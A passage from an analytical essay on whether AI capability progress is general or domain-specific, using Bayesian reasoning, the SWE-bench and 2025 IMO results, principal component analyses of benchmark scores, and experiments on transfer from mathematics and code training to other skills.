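probability of the theory after the result = (prior probability of the theory ÷ overall probability of the result) × probability of the result if the theory is true

A surprising success raises a theory's probability only if the success was less likely overall than under the theory. In the example above, success in the untrained domain had a probability of 0.60 under G and about 0.33 overall, so it multiplied G's probability by 1.8. A proof of a famous open conjecture would be far more surprising than a well-planned exhibition, but because mathematics is a favourable domain, the proof may be about as unlikely under B as under G. If so, it would leave the odds between them unchanged.

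Some methodologists would drop Eckstein's terms. In a talk summarised in the University of Washington's *Bayesian Guidelines for Case Selection* (2019), the political scientist Tasha Fairfield objected that nobody defines most and least likely cases consistently. She recommended choosing cases by expected information gain, which is how much a researcher would learn from a case, averaged over the possible results. She conceded that researchers can't normally calculate it for qualitative work.

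Invented probabilities can illustrate the difference. Information theorists measure the gain from a test in bits, and settling a question with two equally likely answers takes one bit. If G and B are equally likely and W is ruled out, the programming test yields an expected 0.02 bits about which of them is true, while the untrained domain yields 0.21 bits, about ten times as much. Even the untrained domain leaves most of the uncertainty in place, so a researcher would want to test several such domains. Programming is still the better test of whether the methods are weak.

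McKeown doubts that crucial cases can settle much in practice. People with different starting beliefs gradually converge when evidence is plentiful, but when cases are scarce, those beliefs keep their influence, and people can also dispute how likely each theory made the result. Tests of AI are much easier to repeat than great-power wars, but domains that no developer has trained for may also be scarce. Once a benchmark in a new domain attracts attention, developers have a reason to train for it, and it becomes a weaker test of G against B.

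### The argument from failure

Sceptics who think general AI is a long way off often argue from what AI cannot do in its best domains. Besides programming, they mention translation, for which text is abundant. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some jobs suit AI unusually well, because data are plentiful or results are easy to check.
2. A system with general capability could do at least those jobs.
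3. Current systems cannot do them.
4. Therefore current systems are far from general capability.

The second premise is true more or less by definition. If the third is also true, current systems lack general capability. To conclude that they are far from it, sceptics also need the first premise and the assumption that systems which fail under the best conditions will take a long time to succeed there and even longer elsewhere.

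The history of SWE-bench tests that assumption. When the benchmark appeared in October 2023, a sceptic could already have made the full argument, because public code was abundant and automatic tests graded every answer, but GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of the tasks. Two years later, the best agents solved more than 70% of the Verified set. By the summer of 2026, the best score on the harder SWE-bench Pro had passed 80%, though many of its tasks were faulty.

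These scores exaggerate the improvement, because the Verified set was selected for fairer tasks and some models had seen the fixes in training. METR's maintainers would also have rejected about half of the changes that passed. But halving a score of 70% still leaves 35%, about twenty times the 2023 score. Models did fail at these tasks in 2023, but that failure was a very poor predictor of their later performance.

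The argument went wrong because an early failure hardly distinguishes weak methods from strong methods that need more time. Failure raises the probability of W to 80% only if G and B both make success very likely, as the first table assumes. In October 2023, even an enthusiast might have given the best model only a small chance of solving most of SWE-bench. If that chance was 0.10 under G and B and 0.02 under W, failure would have raised the probability of W from 33% to 35%.

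After the reversal, only sceptics who believed in W have to change their minds. Developers put a great deal of data, effort and money into coding during those years, so B predicted the improvement as well as G did.

A failure becomes lasting evidence when it persists after success was expected. Suppose that each new generation of models has a 50% chance of overcoming a certain weakness if the methods are strong, and a 10% chance if they are weak. One generation's failure then favours weak methods by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8 to 1, and four failures in a row favour them by about 10 to 1. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the failures are independent given each hypothesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes for evidence in general. A faulty test breaks that condition because it can make capable models fail in every generation. The pylint task in the Verified set, for example,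 required a function name that the description never mentioned.

Developers must also have tried seriously, since B predicts failure wherever they have not spent money. And something other than the model's ability may be limiting the result. If the computer in a car is too small to run a large model, the car's driving errors are poor evidence about what large models can learn. Similarly, the number of software releases in Demirer and colleagues' data may be small because human reviewers are the bottleneck.

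The remaining failures in programming also call for a closer look at the first premise. In SWE-CoWork's simulated software company, GPT-6 Astra did clearly better when it had the requirements in writing than when it had to collect them from colleagues. Collecting requirements is part of a programmer's job, but it is harder to check automatically than code. We would expect failure at this part of the job if B were true, and it counts against G more than against B. The failures that persisted with full written instructions are harder to explain under either hypothesis, unless faulty tests caused them. Programming is too broad a category for a test of this kind, since one job can include both favourable and unfavourable work.

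### The 2025 mathematical olympiad

Some people argue from success in favourable domains that AI progress is general, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) of July 2025 led to an unusually clear dispute about this argument. The IMO is a six-problem contest for school students. OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded each proof separately and then agreed on a score.

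*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, by Willison, reproduces the announcement by the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei. Wei wrote that the company had achieved the result "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in the use of more computation while answering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "a general-purpose reasoning system", according to a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wei also argued that proofs several pages long are hard to verify, so the result required something beyond training on clear-cut, checkable rewards. If he is right, this matters a great deal for whether the result shows general progress, because most work outside mathematics and code also lacks a clear-cut reward.

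Google DeepMind reported days later that an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think had also solved five problems in ordinary language, and that the olympiad's coordinators had graded its answers. These results were much better than those of the models then available to the public. Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, cites a test of the same problems in which the best public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 13 points, too few for a bronze medal.

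Either a general or a specialised system could win gold. A year earlier, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, had together scored 28 out of 42, which Marcus notes was the highest possible score for a silver medal. A forecast quoted in the forum discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold in 2025, almost entirely because the problems might happen to suit it. If a specialised system had a 70% chance, gold would be only about 1.4 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.7) from a general system, even one that was certain to win. Someone who had thought G and B equally probable should then raise their probability for G from 50% to 59%.

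This calculation slightly understates how surprising OpenAI's result was. The forecast was for a system with formal methods built in, whereas OpenAI's model was a language model that wrote no formal proofs. But the rival hypothesis also covers language models trained heavily on proofs, and nobody had published a reliable estimate of how well those would do.

Commenters in the discussion disagreed about whether proofs are hard to verify. One sceptic replied that a proof can in principle be written in a formal language and checked by a program, so success with proofs is no evidence of competence in messy real-world tasks. Another commenter defended OpenAI and said its researcher Noam Brown had meant that experts need hours to grade such proofs, whereas a program can check a numerical answer instantly. Language models had been much better at numerical answers than at proofs.

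Proofs are harder to grade than numerical answers, so a model that learns from graded proofs has made some progress towards handling unfavourable domains. It is only a little progress, because mathematicians who read a proof carefully nearly always agree on whether it is correct, whereas experts on corporate strategy can disagree for years.

The phrase "general-purpose" is also ambiguous, since it can describe a method or the skill that results. Reinforcement learning is a general-purpose method because developers can apply it to any task with a grader. B requires a method like this, which developers take from domain to domain, paying for tasks and graders in each. Wei's statement about methodology is therefore compatible with B, even if it is entirely accurate. G, however, requires the model's skill to carry over to work it did not practise.

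Outsiders gave different accounts of the model's training. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes a three-person team at OpenAI that set out, a few months before the contest, to use olympiad problems to train a model to think for hours and write proofs. In an online forum for users of the proof language Lean, Asher (2025), in *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, listed what he took to be the known details, including that the model had trained on a large variety of tasks and not largely for the olympiad. Both accounts can be true if olympiad problems were one of many kinds of training task. How much the model's success shows about general progress depends heavily on how large a share of the training they made up.

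The problems were a poor test of originality. Commenters cited difficulty ratings that put five of the six at moderate difficulty or less, for the first time in 20 years. The third problem, usually among the hardest, was rated unusually easy. OpenAI's model produced no solution to the sixth, which only 6 of the 630 human contestants solved completely. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had argued that a medal for a language model would show improvement at proofs and have limited relevance beyond that. Evidence of creative problem-solving would be more interesting, since it would suggest that models can go beyond what resembles their training data. People would have to look for that evidence in the solutions to individual problems, because the medal alone could not reveal it.

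### What disclosure would change

The olympiad result could be strong evidence for G or almost none, depending on facts about training that OpenAI had not published when it announced the medal. Suppose OpenAI had shown that the model never practised writing proofs. The probability of gold might then have been 0.30 under G and 0.05 under B, so someone who began with even odds between the two should end up 86% confident in G. If OpenAI had instead shown that it trained the model on thousands of olympiad proofs, the probabilities might have been 0.90 under G and 0.80 under B, and the same person should end up only 53% confident in G.

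Without disclosure, a reader has to weight each of the two cases by its probability. The sceptic in the forum discussion doubted that the model could have reached gold by transfer from other tasks alone, and most people who know how companies prepare for famous contests would probably agree. If the chance that the model had practised proofs was 90% under either hypothesis, the figures above give gold a probability of 0.84 under G and about 0.73 under B. The reader's probability for G is then 54%, barely higher than if they knew that OpenAI had trained for the contest.

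It would be most useful for developers to disclose which kinds of task the model practised, how much of its training went to each, and what graded the proofs. If the grader was a language model that could assess any written argument, the method might extend to legal or scientific reasoning. If grading depended on reference solutions or a formal checker, developers would need a substitute in other fields. The number of attempts also matters, because a company that runs many models and announces only the best result has an easier task than a contestant.

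Disclosure is also more useful when it comes before the test. According to one commenter's summary, the mathematician Terence Tao holds that a comparison between AI and human contestants meets a professional standard only if the researchers state their method in advance, specify what they are comparing and justify their interpretation. Levy similarly says that researchers using crucial cases should specify beforehand what evidence would lead them to accept or reject a theory.

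A developer could go further by letting outsiders test the same model, without more training, on work that the disclosed training did not include. Some commenters hoped that the release of GPT-5 would allow such a test, but Wei had said that the olympiad model was a separate experiment. Later models have made contest mathematics look easy, which is expected under both G and B.

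## Whether one general ability explains benchmark scores

A single contest can do little to distinguish hypothesis G (progress is general) from hypothesis B (developers build competence domain by domain), but researchers also have scores for dozens of models on dozens of benchmarks. These scores tend to rise together, even on benchmarks that seem to have little in common. In Epoch AI's records, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 85%. Scores also rose from 0% to 25% on the research-level problems of FrontierMath, and from 40% to 66% on a visual test of basic physics. One obvious explanation is that all three tests draw on a single ability, which improved.

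Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, and this is almost as true across categories as within them. Epoch AI computed rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks across many models. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test.

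### A large general component and a small one

Principal component analysis condenses such scores into a few numbers per model. One starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, gives every benchmark a weight, and adds up each model's weighted scores:

component score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K·z_K, with w₁² + w₂² + … + w_K² = 1

Here *z* is a model's score relative to the average on that benchmark, and *K* is the number of benchmarks. The weights are chosen to spread the models out as much as possible. Each later weighted sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variance as possible.

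If scores on K benchmarks are on a common scale and every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the largest component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)*r*) ÷ K of the variance. For four benchmarks, that is 25% if they are uncorrelated and about 78% if they correlate at 0.7. When all the component's weights are positive, a model with a high component score tends to do well on all the benchmarks.

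Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind its capability index, which then combined 39 benchmarks. The largest component accounted for about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, with coding, games and common-sense questions in between. Twelve benchmarks, all of which a program can grade, carried 80% of the total weight. So even if the component reflects a single ability, these scores provide little evidence about whether that ability extends to work that can't be checked automatically.

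Only one other component might be more than noise, and it was borderline when Epoch AI compared it with components from random data of the same shape. It had positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer or does simulated office work, and negative weights on tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the post's author noticed that it separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest, so it was named "Claudiness". Two models from August 2025 fit this pattern. Claude Opus 4.1 narrowly beat GPT-5 on common-sense questions, 60% to 57%, but scored far lower than GPT-5 on visual physics (33% to 66%) and FrontierMath (7% to 25%).

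Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to estimate the rest. It left out benchmarks from before 2023 and models with fewer than eight scores, then filled each remaining gap with an average of scores from the five most similar models, giving closer ones more weight. A model with only eight real scores had more estimated scores than real ones. The method also assumes that models which are alike on some benchmarks are alike on others, which is much of what the analysis is meant to test. If a model was unusually weak on a benchmark it never took, the estimate would hide that weakness. Filling the gaps can therefore make the general component look stronger and specialisation look weaker.

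For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the possible scores were available, so they also analysed smaller blocks with no missing scores. In a block of 11 models and 7 benchmarks, one component accounted for 78% of the variance and two for 91%. In other blocks, the largest component accounted for 86% to 90%. The general component is therefore not just a result of filling in missing scores, though some of these blocks are very small, and a block of six models can never yield more than five components.

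Zeng and Papailiopoulos's smaller component also had several Claude models at one end and competition mathematics at the other. It isn't quite the same as Claudiness, because web search by agents was on the same side as mathematics. They mention research that relates this component to task preparation, which is how much a model trained on the kind of task in the benchmark.

The choice of statistical method also matters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that principal component analysis doesn't account for a benchmark's quirks, such as its wording or answer format, whereas a latent factor model estimates a separate error for each test. But accounting for these errors can't explain why the scores still correlate once the errors are removed.

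### Two explanations, one table of scores

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, which are close to hypotheses G and B. In the "deep" world, a developer who improves one underlying ability improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers work on them all at once.

The history of AI contains examples of both. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models, by contrast, learned to predict ordinary web text and soon overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

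An invented example shows why we cannot tell the two worlds apart from the scores alone. Three laboratories have budgets of 1, 10 and 100, and each divides its budget equally among four skills. The skills are unrelated, so spending on one does not improve the others. Each skill's score rises with the logarithm of spending, so every tenfold increase adds 20 points in programming, 25 in mathematics, 15 in translation and 10 in legal drafting.

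| Budget | Programming | Mathematics | Translation | Legal drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 50 | 45 | 65 | 20 |
| 100 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 30 |

Every pair of columns has a correlation of 1. When the scores are put on a common scale, one component explains all the variance, with a weight of 0.5 on each skill. Someone who saw only this table would find a perfect general factor, even though the only thing linking the skills within each laboratory is the size of its budget.

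The result barely changes when laboratories have different priorities. If the middle laboratory spends 40% of its money on programming, 10% on mathematics and 25% on each of the other skills, and the richest laboratory swaps the shares for programming and mathematics, the general component still accounts for 96% of the variance. The other 4% separates programming from mathematics. The effect is small because scores rise with the logarithm of spending. Spending 1.6 times as much on programming adds about 4 points, whereas a tenfold larger budget adds 20.

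The real data roughly follow this pattern, with a large general component and a small one that matches a developer's priorities. But one shared ability that rose with the logarithm of the total budget would have produced exactly the same table and, with some specialisation added, something like Claudiness. A strong general component is about as likely under B as under G, so it barely changes the odds between them.

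Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. That seems a fair reading of a borderline component, since there would have been no such gap if gains in coding had carried over fully to mathematics.

### What remains after allowing for time and preparation

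Part of the general component comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so scores on two benchmarks will correlate strongly if the models tested span many years. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) subtracted the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. After the subtraction, the largest component still accounted for 77% of the variance, down from 90%.

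Time is therefore not the whole explanation, but models released on the same date can still differ greatly in size and cost. OpenAI released GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano on the same day. In Epoch AI's records, GPT-5 scored 85% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-5 nano about 67%. The scores were 25% and 8% on FrontierMath, and 66% and 37% on visual physics. Subtracting the trend over time does not remove such differences, and either hypothesis can explain them.

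Krakauer also subtracted the general component to look for specialised abilities. The remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and he interprets the mostly negative values as a sign of specialisation that the general component had hidden. However, the subtraction itself makes the average negative. If five benchmarks have equal weights, what remains of a model's five scores must add up to zero, so a surplus on one benchmark means a deficit elsewhere. If the remainders also vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, are more informative than the average.

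Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested the role of preparation more directly by giving every model the same fine-tuning on a benchmark's kind of task before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* reports that benchmarks that had ranked the models inconsistently then ranked them in largely the same order. A single factor could describe nearly all the scores. A base model's accuracy at predicting text before the fine-tuning also predicted its scores afterwards.

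This is the best statistical evidence here that the general component reflects something real. If the component existed only because some developers prepared their models for more tests than others did, equal preparation should have weakened it. Instead, the component became stronger. The result shows that some models learn more than others from the same training, whatever the subject. It does not establish transfer, because every model was trained on each task before being tested on it.

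That points to a possibility between the deep and contingent worlds. A larger network trained on more text may be better at everything, while later practice in mathematics may improve only mathematics. The scores would then have a common cause, even though progress in the favourable domains would hardly transfer to others. Progress in coding would indicate general progress if it came from a better base model, but not if it came from more practice at coding.

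### The comparison with human intelligence

People's test scores show the same pattern. As Krakauer recounts, Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed a single underlying quantity, *g*, to explain the correlation. One could argue that if this correlation is good evidence of general intelligence in people, it is good evidence in models too.

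Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, examined 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for people. They suggest that part of the difference comes from the tests. Language models don't get tired and can answer hundreds of questions, which makes their scores unusually reliable, and the 12 tests covered a narrower range of abilities than a full intelligence test, with nothing on spatial ability. Another early study, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos summarise, examined 29 models and found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

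Those studies cover models from before reinforcement learning with automatic graders became a standard part of training. Krakauer suspected that the general factor was already breaking up as reasoning models arrived, because the largest component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64% on four benchmarks. But the 64% figure is based on only four models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models and 10 benchmarks and again found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance.

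However strong the factor is, the comparison with humans fails in one important respect, because people who take an intelligence test normally haven't practised its questions. If a child with a large vocabulary also solves unfamiliar picture puzzles, few would suspect that a tutor had coached the child in both. Coaching is a serious possibility with models, because developers know the popular benchmarks and, as Krakauer notes, optimise their models against them. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and each new model is meant to improve on the last. Comparing them is a little like testing children aged 6 to 16 together, where shoe size would correlate with reading ability because both increase with age.

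The strength of the general factor also depends on which models are included. Most models in these tables are products that their developers want to be good at everything. A program that only plays Go would do very well on one test and fail the rest, and a table with many such programs would have a much weaker general factor. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own domain.

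Psychologists also disagree about whether *g* is a single ability in people. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity that is very well established, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the regularity could arise without such a capacity, because different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes. According to a more recent theory, mutualism, separate abilities help each other grow during childhood. In language models, the shared processes Thomson described could include something as simple as following instructions, which almost every benchmark requires.

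Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, the result of what models have been taught. The same doubt applies to capability indices. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, because modelling assumptions determine the distances between points on its scale. A steady rise in the index therefore need not mean that any single ability has grown steadily.

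### How many dimensions intelligence has

The dispute can also be framed as one about how many dimensions, or separate quantities, are needed to describe what a system can do. If a few are enough, an AI that became far better than people at mathematics and programming should also be able to learn most other work quickly, but there is no reason to expect this if a great many are needed.

A high score in mathematics may identify a generally capable AI model even if training it on more mathematics would do little for its other work. Similarly, students who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard subjects well, so an employer could reasonably select trainees by their mathematics results. Those results are useful for selection because they reflect an ability the students largely had already. But a country that taught only mathematics would soon be short of nurses and electricians, because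 mathematics lessons don't supply the knowledge those jobs need.

Sceptics who think that intelligence has many dimensions explain differences between people mainly by brain hardware. On this view, clever people's brains learn and apply the same large stock of specific methods as other people's, but faster and more reliably; they don't have a few general tricks of thought that others lack. These sceptics would expect even an explosive improvement in AI mathematics and programming to take decades to spread through the economy, because an AI that excelled at both would not learn other jobs much faster.

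The best reply to the sceptics is that if a larger or better-trained base model is like a better brain, improving it should help in every domain, including those without automatic checks. Zhang and colleagues' result fits this reply. The sceptics can still be right that training in mathematics and code will not produce such a general advantage, so whether progress will be general depends on where future improvements come from.

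*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* defends the idea of general intelligence by comparing it to physical strength. Arm and leg strength tend to be correlated because the muscles are similar and belong to the same body, much as verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, correlate at 0.72. The essay's second reason is that athletes and body-builders work on every kind of strength, and so have more of each. This second mechanism is an example of the contingent world, because a body-builder has strong arms and strong legs partly from doing separate exercises for each.

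*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* calls the objection a quibble, like dismissing machines larger than people because "largeness" is ill-defined. This is persuasive if AI overtakes people on every dimension, since the exact definition would then make no difference, but less so while AI's advantages are uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, in patterns unfamiliar from people. If so, someone who sees an AI write excellent programs cannot infer its other abilities as they would a human programmer's.

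Many dimensions of ability would not prevent broad progress either. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to adding one kind of task after another to the training data. But in a contingent world, developers would have to pay for each improvement, so progress would stay broad only as long as they could keep funding it.

### A test of something unusual

Epoch AI proposes looking for an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores correlate with the general component. The psychologist Douglas Detterman made a similar proposal in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz game Jeopardy!. As Ilić and Gignac describe it, he wanted intelligence researchers to write a new set of tests. At the easier level, programmers could supply data and methods after seeing what the tests required. At the harder level, the machine could use only what it already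 had.

In the example of the three laboratories, testing the models on a fifth skill that nobody had spent money on would distinguish the two explanations. The richest laboratory's model would do no better than the poorest's if all skills were unrelated, but the models would rank in their usual order if one shared ability explained the scores. Real results would be less clear, because a richer developer's model has also been trained on more text, some of which may happen to help with the fifth skill.

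Epoch AI says outsiders cannot tell which abilities count as unusual because they do not know what models saw in training. It adds that new benchmarks tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which could make unusual abilities look less related to the general component than they are. The small number of models is also a problem. With 20 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

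Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a possible test in July called EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to measure whether AI systems learn from experience. The systems struggled, but that alone is not evidence against a shared ability, which could exist and still be too weak for the game. It would be more informative to know whether models with higher general scores did better, but no one can measure that if every model scores close to zero.

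Even a clear correlation between benchmark scores could come from better base models instead of transfer. To separate these two explanations, researchers would have to train one copy of a base model on mathematics or code and compare it with the original on unrelated work.

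## Whether training on mathematics and code improves other skills

Several research groups have run experiments of this kind, testing a model on many kinds of work before and after training on mathematics or code alone. For legal work, for example:

transfer from mathematics = score on legal tasks after mathematics training − score before it

Size, original data and a developer's priorities can explain score differences between finished products, but not between two models that differ only in extra training on mathematics and code. The extra training can lower a score as well as raise it, because it can damage skills the model already had.

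A 6-point gain is hard to interpret without a comparison. Dividing it by the model's gain in mathematics shows how much of the improvement carried over. Another option is to train a second copy of the model directly on legal tasks and divide by that copy's gain. If mathematics training raises the legal score from 40 to 46 and legal training raises it from 40 to 60, the gain from mathematics training is 6/20, or 30%, of the gain from legal training. This percentage would help a company decide whether to pay for legal training.

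### Practising mathematics and imitating solutions

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. This base model comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and has 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). One copy learned by RLVR. The other two learned by SFT from a larger Qwen model's solutions, after the researchers discarded those with wrong answers. For one SFT copy, the larger model generated long reasoning before each answer, and for the other it answered directly.

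The researchers tested the copies on four mathematics benchmarks and eight others. Four of the eight, which they called "other reasoning", covered science questions, programming, planning, and exams for healthcare specialists. The other four, which they called "non-reasoning", covered answering questions about a passage, common sense about time, following instructions when a program can check the result, and detecting invented facts.

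Their Transferability Index compares gains in proportion to the starting scores:

relative gain on a benchmark = (score after − score before) ÷ score before

index = mean relative gain in the other group ÷ mean relative gain in mathematics × 100%

An index of 50% means that the other group's relative gain was half that of mathematics. The table gives the scores for the RLVR copy and for the SFT copy that imitated long thinking. The relative gains and their means are calculated from those scores.

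| Benchmark | Before | After RLVR | Relative gain | After SFT | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | +328% | 52.0 | +300% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | +309% | 37.0 | +298% |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | +45% | 85.0 | +41% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | +21% | 25.0 | −10% |
| *Mean, mathematics* | | | *+176%* | | *+157%* |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | +35% | 55.9 | +31% |
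| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | +37% | 21.9 | −26% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | +511% | 68.6 | +541% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | +7% | 34.8 | −7% |
| *Mean, other reasoning* | | | *+148%* | | *+135%* |
| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | +182% | 1.7 | −83% |
| MC-TACO (time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | +9% | 38.2 | −44% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | +1% | 42.3 | −39% |
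| HaluEval (invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | +14% | 2.3 | −94% |
| *Mean, non-reasoning* | | | *+52%* | | *−65%* |

Calculated from Huan and colleagues' scores, the index for other reasoning is 84% for RLVR (148 ÷ 176) and 86% for SFT, which puts SFT slightly ahead. However, they print 79.6% for RLVR and 68.6% for SFT. They also print an average of 60.0 for the RLVR copy on the other-reasoning tests, although its four scores average 51.0. For non-reasoning tasks, the index is 29% for RLVR (52 ÷ 176) and −41% for SFT, which matches their printed values.

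A larger problem is that one benchmark in each group accounts for most of the index. Without ACPBench, RLVR's 84% on other reasoning falls to 15%, and SFT's 86% falls to about −1%. Without CoQA, RLVR's 29% on non-reasoning tasks falls to about 5%. The base model scored very low on both, so a moderate gain in points counts as a huge relative gain. The index also becomes erratic when a model has barely improved at mathematics, because the divisor is then small. This is why the SFT copy that imitated direct answers has an index of 742% on other reasoning.

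The jump on ACPBench may have little to do with reasoning. Guessing on its four-option questions would score 25%, so a base model that scores 10.7% is probably failing to give its answers in the required form. All three trained copies rose to between 65% and 69%, regardless of how they were trained. Some of SFT's losses may also come from how the model answers rather than what it can do. In HaluEval, the model judges whether a statement is true or invented, so a score of 2.3% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. When asked for a resignation email, the SFT copy produced text full of words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" from its mathematical thinking. Such habits make a model worse to use, but it may still have the knowledge.

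The scores are more informative than the index. RLVR on mathematics alone raised scores on all eight other benchmarks. The gains were large in science (15 points) and programming (11 points), but small in healthcare exams (under 3 points) and instruction following (under 1 point). SFT on the same problems lowered scores on six of the eight. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 models that other groups published. On non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT models in their detailed comparison had a negative index, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one.

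One possible reason RLVR did less damage than SFT is that the model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly adjusts how often it does things it could already do. SFT pushes it towards another model's wording at every token. On the instruction-following test, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far token probabilities had moved, was 0.019 for the RLVR copy and 0.283 for the SFT copy that imitated direct answers. However, the SFT runs also used a learning rate 50 times as high, so each update could change the model far more. Such rates are common for SFT, but a lower one might have done less damage, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the training method.

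### From mathematics to law, finance and medicine

Of these eight benchmarks outside mathematics, only the healthcare exams test professional knowledge. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested it more thoroughly in *Breaking Barriers* and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used 16 benchmarks in three groups: mathematics, code, and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers law, finance, medicine and checking statements against tables.

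They first compared 18 published models before and after reinforcement learning. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 percentage points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.27 points on the knowledge-intensive tasks. Gains transferred easily between mathematics and code. Models trained only on code improved by 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in mathematics.

An average loss of 0.27 points is close to no effect, but the individual results vary widely. In one family of coding models, the 7-billion-parameter version lost 23 points outside its training domain and the 14-billion-parameter version gained 24. In 8 of the 18 models, training had not raised scores in the domain it was meant for, so there was no gain to transfer. Some of the benchmarks may also have measured whether models answered in the expected format. A model built on Llama 3.1 for finance fell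 from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions that people normally answer with yes, no or maybe. Random answers would score much higher.

Hu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment too. They used RLVR to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The settings were the same for all three, but each copy trained on 40,000 problems from a different group. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost an average of 1.8 points elsewhere, and both changes were statistically significant. It improved at code but did notably worse on the knowledge-intensive tasks. The copy trained on code also did significantly worse on those tasks.

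The third copy practised on 40,000 knowledge-intensive problems, but it got worse at knowledge-intensive tasks and better at mathematics. Since practice on roughly the right kind of problem did not improve the model's scores, the failure of 40,000 mathematics problems to do so is only weak evidence against transfer to law and medicine. Hu and colleagues explain the result by the diversity of knowledge-intensive tasks, since practice in one professional field may not help in another. Another possibility is that such a small model lacks facts it cannot learn by practising reasoning, such as the contents of a statute or how two drugs interact.

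A different reinforcement learning algorithm gave nearly the same figures. The results differed somewhat for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which, after training on mathematics, gained 6.5 points in mathematics and a small but statistically significant 1.4 points elsewhere. In the main setup, the gap between gains in mathematics and gains elsewhere grew during the first pass through the training problems and then levelled off.

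### From mathematics to conversation

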